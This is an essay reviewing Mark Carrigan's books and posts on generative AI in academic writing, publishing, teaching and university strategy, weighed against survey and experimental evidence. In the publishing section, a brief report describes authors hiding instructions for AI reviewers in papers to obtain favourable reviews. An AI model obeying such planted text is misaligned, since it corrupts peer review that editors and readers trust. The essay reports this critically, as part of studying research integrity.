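When Carrigan turns to teaching, he worries about damaged trust between staff and students and about unreliable AI detectors. Early evidence supported him on detectors. OpenAI withdrew its own in July 2023 because of low accuracy. That same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of a set of essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of honest essays would flag 200 out of 20,000, leaving students facing accusations they can't easily disprove.

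Researchers can estimate AI use across a large body of writing far more reliably than they can identify it in a single text. Topaz and colleagues cite a recent estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of LLM-assisted writing. Even if that figure is accurate, it does not justify accusing a particular author. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex language is becoming an unreliable sign of a paper's quality.

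None of this measures trust directly. In the summer of 2023, Watermeyer, Phipps and colleagues (2023) surveyed 284 UK academics for *Generative AI and the Automating of Academia*, and the responses showed signs of suspicion among staff. One professor said that "some colleagues who are not particularly good writers" were using the tools to write faster.

### The forecast for publishing

Carrigan outlined his forecast well before the book. In *Generative AI and the unceasing acceleration of academic writing*, Carrigan (2023) asked whether automating parts of the work would "simply lead to more writing". He quoted a 2015 estimate that journals were already publishing about 2.5 million articles a year. He thought academics were "weirdly inarticulate" about why they publish, and therefore likely to use faster writing tools to write more.

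The survey that summer was consistent with this. About half of the respondents used generative AI for work, and 83% expected to use it more. Watermeyer and colleagues concluded that the tools extended the dysfunctions of an overworked profession at least as much as they relieved them. The researchers recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media, so the percentages can't be generalised to all UK academics.

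In the book this becomes a "coming crisis of scholarly publishing" (p. 152). Tom Redshaw, in a review Carrigan quotes in *Lovely review of Generative AI for Academics*, says Carrigan feared spam books, spam articles, automated editing and more "salami-slicing", in which researchers split one study into several papers. Carrigan also predicts continual waves of spam and fraud that automated defences never overcome for long (p. 125).

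The volume of academic writing has certainly grown, and Kusumegi and colleagues found that LLM use speeds up manuscript production. Spam articles have also appeared, some of them bizarre. Alan Said, a computer scientist at Gothenburg, learned from a Google Scholar alert that a paper he had never seen had been published under his name. After he complained, the paper stayed up under someone else's name, and two days later under a third person's. A Times Higher Education investigation, retold in 机器之心's *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* (2026), found a group of obscure journals attributing AI-generated papers to famous researchers. Other papers are credited to people who don't exist. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) describes invented scholars with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, and La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores "fantasmas" de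 IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026) reports a preliminary count of 1,655 records credited to apparently fictitious authors.

Most of the damage that researchers have measured is in ordinary papers, though spam is more conspicuous. Zhao and colleagues compared the rate of untraceable references with its level before LLMs and estimated that about 147,000 invented references entered four large collections of papers in 2025. That August, invented references made up 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences, law and humanities. Few papers had mostly invented references. Many more had one or two among real ones, as one would expect if busy people accepted LLM suggestions without checking them.

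A separate audit of biomedical papers, also led by Topaz, found the same trend. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*.

| Period | Papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

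Publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers, so counting retractions would badly understate the problem. Peer review also catches little of it. When Zhao's team traced biology preprints to their published versions, 85% of the invented references remained.

There is less evidence on automated editing. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* reports that some published papers contained instructions addressed to AI reviewers, which suggests that authors expect it. Thorp, in *Hating and loving AI in 2026*, complains that incomplete AI reviewing lets bad work through, but also says that Science, the journal he edits, uses AI to catch altered images. Those checks improve papers but cost more, because people have to read the reports and deal with any problems identified. This is almost the opposite of the cheap, unattended editing Carrigan feared, though Science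 can afford staff that many journals can't.

The audits do not cover salami-slicing or spam books. On articles, Carrigan was right about the direction of change and mostly right about the motive. Whether it amounts to a "crisis" is arguable, since invented material was detected in only one paper in 277, but that rate had risen tenfold in just over two years.

### Norms and rules

Carrigan proposes that academics develop norms themselves, "independently of university rule and policymaking" (p. 162). He expects this to take time, writing that "rules are quick, norms are slow" (p. 163). When a UCLA literature course adopted an AI-assisted textbook in December 2024, he warned in *Interview with Inside Higher Education about AI text books* that without "clear professional norms" human scholarship might survive mainly in elite institutions, while financial pressure led to automation elsewhere.

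Within four months of ChatGPT's release, as Carrigan noted at the time, Science and Springer Nature had both banned it as a co-author. Science's editor regarded using its text as plagiarism, while Nature allowed it if authors documented it. More recently, arXiv has threatened a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked LLM output, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. Penalties of this kind will fall mostly on newcomers. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers contained invented references had 62% fewer earlier publications than senior authors of comparable papers.

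Norms are harder to find. The qualitative researchers' open letter is a clear attempt to set one, but other qualitative researchers promptly rejected it. Specialists also disagree about what should happen to a paper with an invented reference. According to Retraction Watch, two former editors of leading medical journals argued in The Lancet that journals should retract it. Topaz would correct a paper if one or two invented references were incidental, and retract it only if they were central to its conclusions. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, thinks real references that AI has described inaccurately or chosen with bias are a bigger problem, and that nobody can yet detect them.

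Disclosure of AI use has progressed the most. Topaz and colleagues state that they used Claude to edit their paper and write analysis code, and Davidson described his use of AI in similar detail. But journals often require such statements, so it is hard to tell how much of this disclosure reflects a norm rather than compliance with journal rules.

Near the end of the book, Carrigan tests readers' own norms by asking how they would react if they discovered that generative AI had written all of it. "Would you feel cheated?" he asks (p. 160). He also asks whether the discovery would devalue what they had read and whether they would still cite it. Readers of a manual of software commands might reasonably not feel cheated, since the commands either work or they don't. But this book's main evidence is a year of one scholar's experiments, and if nobody had carried them out, readers would have lost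 that evidence as well as an author.

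## What reviewers said and how Carrigan's view changed

Most reviewers liked the book, largely for its idea of the LLM as an interlocutor. Carrigan posted an extract from Tom Redshaw's review for the journal Sociology, in which Redshaw thought this idea fitted a long tradition of research on how society shapes technology. In a review that Carrigan reposted in *Another review of Generative AI for Academics*, Emma Craddock of The Sociological Review singled out the advice to treat the systems as conversation partners. The ecologist Stephen Heard compared the book with two others and called it "the most bullish of the three" about AI. He still approved, because its techniques seemed to help people build writing skills rather than replace those skills, which he had been arguing LLMs could do.

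The data scientist Bruno Gonçalves also praised the book, for treating generative AI as "a set of tools that demand judgment", though Carrigan argues in it against the word "tool". Carrigan quotes the passage in *Generative AI for Academics is a brisk, sensible map*. Gonçalves recommended the book for policy discussions in departments and labs, so readers can evidently take the practical advice without the theory.

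Craddock and Glessmer both took the book as a reason to hesitate before using generative AI. Craddock cited Carrigan's remark that people who start using AI can find it hard to imagine working without it, and told readers to "think hard before diving in". Glessmer called this her most important lesson from the book. She thinks generative AI is addictive for many people, and notes that no long-term studies of this exist. This is a slightly odd response from two sympathetic readers of a guide to using LLMs, but Carrigan invited it by admitting how late he thought about the ethics.

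Much of this praise circulates as extracts chosen by Carrigan or his publisher, and authors seldom choose critical ones. But Heard and Glessmer both published long, favourable reviews on their own sites, so selection probably doesn't explain all of the praise. Selection does affect how Milan Stürmer's review comes across. The bookseller Akademika quotes his approving line that the book is a guide for reflection and not for writing better prompts, while Carrigan himself posted a much less flattering passage.

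### Stürmer's objection

Stürmer had written the 2023 review of *Resisting AI* with Carrigan, so he was hardly a hostile reader. His objection, published in *Postdigital Science and Education* and quoted in Carrigan's *A review essay on Generative AI for Academics*, has two parts. The first concerns the distinction between thinking with an LLM and using it as a substitute for thought. Stürmer suspects that people develop and maintain the ability to think with an LLM through the kinds of reading and writing that LLMs may displace.

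Scholars who trained before LLMs can usually tell whether an LLM is helping them or doing the work for them. The sociologist with the food-bank paper knew the summary was wrong because she knew what she had meant to argue. A student whose first draft came from a chatbot would have nothing to compare the summary with. Stürmer therefore leaves open whether thinking with an LLM "can sustain its own condition of possibility". Carrigan had already accepted that good prompting depends on cultural capital, but Stürmer asks where the next generation will get it.

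Experiments on learning give this worry some support. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising maths. Some used an ordinary chatbot, some used a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers, and some had no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but when its users sat an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI. They did not think they had learned less, which is close to what Stürmer feared. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

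Adults with some training show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those who coded by hand. Within the AI group, people who asked conceptual questions or wanted explanations scored much higher than people who let the assistant write the code. These results seem to fit Carrigan's distinction. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so better learners may simply have been more likely to ask questions.

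Studies of writing have produced conflicting results. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups. In a later session, some of the ChatGPT users and unaided writers swapped conditions, and those who had started without ChatGPT remembered their essays better. This session comes closer than the other experiments to addressing Stürmer's question, because it varied whether people wrote with or without ChatGPT first, but only 18 people returned for it.

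Lira and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning not cheating* that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool later wrote better ones without it than people who had practised alone, even though they had put less effort into practising. Seeing an AI-written example helped about as much. Cover letters have a fairly standard form that people can learn from a good example, which is less true of scholarly arguments.

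So Heard and Stürmer are both right: people can build skills with an LLM, but they often won't if left alone with an ordinary one. In the Turkish study, teachers designed the hints, whereas Carrigan's advice relies on users to discipline their own use. None of these studies lasted long enough to settle the generational claim, and people who were fourteen when ChatGPT came out are only now reaching university.

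Novices may also be the keenest to use AI. Glessmer cites research by Stephanie Tully and colleagues, who found that people who know less about how AI works are more likely to adopt it, partly because it seems magical to them. In *Are we jumping the gun when it comes to AI literacy?*, Abdelmawgoud (2026) proposes teaching students their discipline first and working with AI afterwards. The proposal comes from an opinion piece, not a study. It is a sensible response to Stürmer's objection, but it would be hard to enforce when students already have chatbots on their phones.

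The objection is weaker against the book as a guide for established academics, who learned to read and write without LLMs. But even for them, literacy may not be enough. Stürmer, the kind of well-trained scholar for whom the method should work, agreed with Carrigan's enthusiasm "on an abstract level" but could never have conversations with the systems as meaningful as Carrigan's, and found that they suited his own habits and routines much less well.

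In the second part of his objection, he wonders how far he should change his own practice to accommodate conversational agents, and expects that the decision may not remain his. If adoption spreads and academic work accelerates further, using them "might no longer be a choice", at least for people without permanent posts. Someone on a ten-month contract, competing with applicants who have twice as many papers, may not feel as free as a professor to avoid LLMs because they spoil the pleasure of writing.

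Watermeyer and colleagues described the conditions for this competitive pressure in 2023. They wrote that academics overwork in advance to make up for harsh peer review, unpredictable student evaluations and uncounted tasks, and that LLMs offer them some relief. The later finding that LLM use speeds up manuscript production makes the pressure more plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone has lost a job by not using LLMs. Glessmer, citing work by Anja Møgelvang and colleagues, writes that the people most critical of generative AI use it least, so their careers may suffer if employers reward its use, particularly women's careers.

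Universities are adding to the pressure, though mostly by offering AI tools rather than requiring them. Times Higher Education's *Caution urged over blanket roll-out of AI to staff and students* (2026) reports that the University of Manchester, where Carrigan works, became the first in the world to promise Microsoft's Copilot to all its 65,000 students and staff. Kaśka Porayska-Pomsta, who directs the UCL Knowledge Lab, objected that a roll-out on this scale implies that everyone ought to be using generative AI, whatever their subject. Nobody at Manchester has to use Copilot, but a lecturer who declines it is now turning down something her employer has paid for, rather than just not buying it.

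### The abandoned second book

Carrigan had meanwhile been writing a second book, about taking care over writing instead of rushing through it with an LLM. In April 2025 he abandoned it and posted much of the manuscript as a long series of blog chapters. He said he had lost interest in it and wanted to concentrate on one thing at a time. Seeing how much he could now produce had made him care more about the quality of his writing, so dropping the book was consistent with his argument.

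In some chapters of *Generative AI and the Anxieties of Academic Writing*, Carrigan is less confident than he was in *Generative AI for Academics* about what an LLM can do for a writer. In the earlier book, the main benefit came from having to say exactly what one meant. He now asks instead whether writers are present while they write or just watching the clock. He quotes the philosopher Gillian Rose, who described writing as a mixture of discipline and miracle in which some of what appears on the page comes from beyond the writer's control. He warns that people who use conversational agents purely to extend their control may lose access to the source of their ideas.

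This complicates the idea of the interlocutor, because it means more articulation isn't always better. An academic who explains an idea more and more precisely to Claude is following the book's advice, but she may also be settling too early on what the idea is. Carrigan doesn't say the two books conflict, and they needn't, since a writer can explore first and explain later.

Paul Graham Raven, a science fiction writer with a doctorate, responded sharply to the chapters in *help us elaborate upon what we are trying to say*, a post on his blog, Velcro City. He called Carrigan the only academic he knew of who had seriously tried to criticise LLMs while also using them heavily. But it "staggers" him that Carrigan reached the perverse incentives of publish-or-perish so late in such a deep investigation. Raven was not reviewing the 2024 book, and he had read only one of the chapters in full and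 skimmed a few others.

Raven's explanation is that Carrigan thinks too well of people. Carrigan enjoys writing and assumed that most academics do too, but most of the academics Raven knew found it difficult almost by definition. In the engineering department where Raven spent much of his time, people regarded writing up as a deeply unpleasant obstacle to the real work. Academics already had ways of avoiding it, such as buying ready-made articles from paper mills or handing the writing to postdocs, doctoral students and research assistants, and LLMs tempt everybody else to avoid it too.

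Raven is wrong about the dates. Carrigan had been writing about the acceleration of academic publishing since March 2023. In his launch post for the first book, *Generative AI for Academics is out next week* (Carrigan, 2024), he also warned against adopting LLMs primarily to increase output, and said that scholars needed thoughtful approaches before institutional pressures forced them to act. He had not overlooked people who struggle, either. In the chapter on anxiety, he says that the temptation to outsource is strongest where writing is hardest.

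But Raven has a good point that if the incentives are as bad as Carrigan says, advice to reflect will mostly reach people already inclined to reflect. The invented references that later turned up in ordinary papers look like the work of people who wanted to get the writing over with. Raven thinks that only a complete overhaul of academic incentives, and a moral revolution in attitudes to technology, would keep scholars from skipping the difficulty that makes writing worthwhile. "You'll forgive me, I hope, for not holding my breath", he adds. That is a bleak standard, and one could accept his diagnosis and still hope that smaller changes would help.

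### From scholars to institutions

In January 2026, when he posted Redshaw's review, Carrigan wrote that he felt "a bit conflicted" about *Generative AI for Academics* a year on, but did not say why. He added that reflexivity isn't sufficient, "to put it mildly", to solve the problems that new technology creates, though he still thought it was necessary. He had never claimed in the book that reflexivity would be enough, and according to Redshaw he acknowledged there that wider economic forces were pushing adoption. Still, he placed his hopes largely in academics. In an essay for Social Science Space that names the book as his latest, he wrote that the choices academics make now, alongside many others, will shape the AI university.

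His later posts suggest one reason for the change. In *The three structural trends shaping the AI crisis in higher education*, Carrigan (2026) argues that "the space for reflexivity is diminishing". He points out that users have less need to explain themselves to chatbots, that companies are building automation into everyday software, and that wearable AI blurs the boundary between the person and the technology. An academic can decide whether to open ChatGPT, but it is harder to make a considered decision about a suggestion that appears in the middle of a sentence. One commenter on the Times Higher Education report, who uses AI for a few specific purposes, wished it were possible to turn it off in Word.

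If this is right, Carrigan's remedy has become harder to apply, for reasons that have little to do with academics' character. He had relied on new technology to disrupt people's routines, but software that fits smoothly into those routines won't disrupt them.

He set out a different remedy in *The AI Crisis in Higher Education: A Strategic Proposal* (2026), a short open-access book. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *The AI Crisis in Higher Education*, says the central danger the book describes is lock-in, where a university comes to depend on an AI supplier that can then raise the price or restrict usage. Carrigan argues that universities are vulnerable because they lack the institutional capacity to respond to change, and that they must keep building it "while the ground shifts beneath our feet". Downes lists the book's proposals as learning networks, forums for discussion, distributed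 governance, professional development, technology deployment and learning designers who understand LLMs.

The two remedies are more alike than the titles suggest. The first book advised academics to learn from others in a similar field, and the second recommends that universities connect professional development to the networks in which academics already gather by discipline or shared problem. The main difference is who organises and pays for this. Norms that academics develop for themselves cost a university nothing but require time and security, whereas a university would have to pay learning designers. The new proposal answers part of Stürmer's second worry, because a lecturer on a short contract could get training and a say in the rules without having to invent her own practice at weekends. It doesn't address the publishing incentives that bothered Raven, at least in Downes's summary.

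Carrigan's job may also have influenced him. The University of Manchester's *Join us for the launch of 'The AI Crisis in Higher Education'* describes him as an Associate Dean responsible for digital education in the humanities, and a faculty's problems differ from those of one scholar with a draft. The change wasn't sudden, though. The list of his posts on higher education shows that he was already asking whether universities would seize on generative AI as a short-term funding fix before he abandoned the writing book.

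Some evidence supports the claim about weak institutions. An audit by the Higher Education Policy Institute, reported in Times Higher Education's *University AI policies ‘promise support but deliver surveillance’* (2026), found that two-fifths of UK universities had no publicly accessible AI policy. According to the audit, many of the existing policies used the language of education but operated as "compliance instruments". The two-fifths figure probably overstates how many universities lack a policy, since some may have internal ones that outsiders can't see.

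Carrigan doesn't expect a better policy to solve the problem of AI in assessment. When Manchester introduced its own policy on AI in teaching and learning, Carrigan (2026), in *AI in higher education is going to get worse*, called it a wicked problem, meaning one that offers only better or worse trade-offs. He argued that no scheme for classifying permitted uses would bring back the situation before ChatGPT. He called a deeper conversation about teaching and learning "a necessary condition" for progress, much as he had described reflexivity in January. Both claims are plausible but rather safe, because a lack of progress wouldn't show that either was unnecessary.

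The same concern with relationships runs through both books. An early Amazon reviewer of *Generative AI for Academics*, quoted in Carrigan's *The first reviews of Generative AI for Academics have arrived*, thought the book had identified the scariest thing about AI, its ability to destroy trust between staff and students. The education researcher Neil Selwyn interviewed Carrigan about the new book in November 2026. The notes to Education Technology Society's *The AI crisis in universities … and what we might do about it* describe many of the problems as "a crisis in trust".

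Carrigan is most specific about money. In *Buying enterprise AI is not a magic wand*, Carrigan (2026) criticises a plan by Universities UK, which represents the country's universities, to give every undergraduate access to AI tools. Universities UK notes that the share of students whose university provides such tools rose from 9% to 38% in two years, and warns of a gap between students with access and students without. Carrigan asks whether there is any evidence that cost prevents students from trying the technology. He thinks nearly everyone can use some model, but some students pay for unrestricted use of the best ones while others use free versions. A university that promised to close that gap would be committing to provide unlimited use of the most expensive models.

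He and Richard Whittle of the University of Salford expect pricing changes that could make such a promise too expensive for IT budgets. This is a forecast, and the risk is smaller for a university that can switch suppliers or run an open model itself. He also objects, regardless of price, that students don't learn to use AI well just because they have it, and that buying it may take money and attention away from teaching. He worries that universities will buy enterprise AI to avoid the harder work.

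Carrigan wrote this about a national plan, but it also applies, awkwardly, to his own employer. Manchester had already signed its deal with Microsoft, and in an earlier post he had given four reasons why Copilot is a poor alternative to Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. But as well as providing accounts, the university held about fifty listening sessions and set up a student advisory group. Staff raised the implications for teaching among their main concerns.
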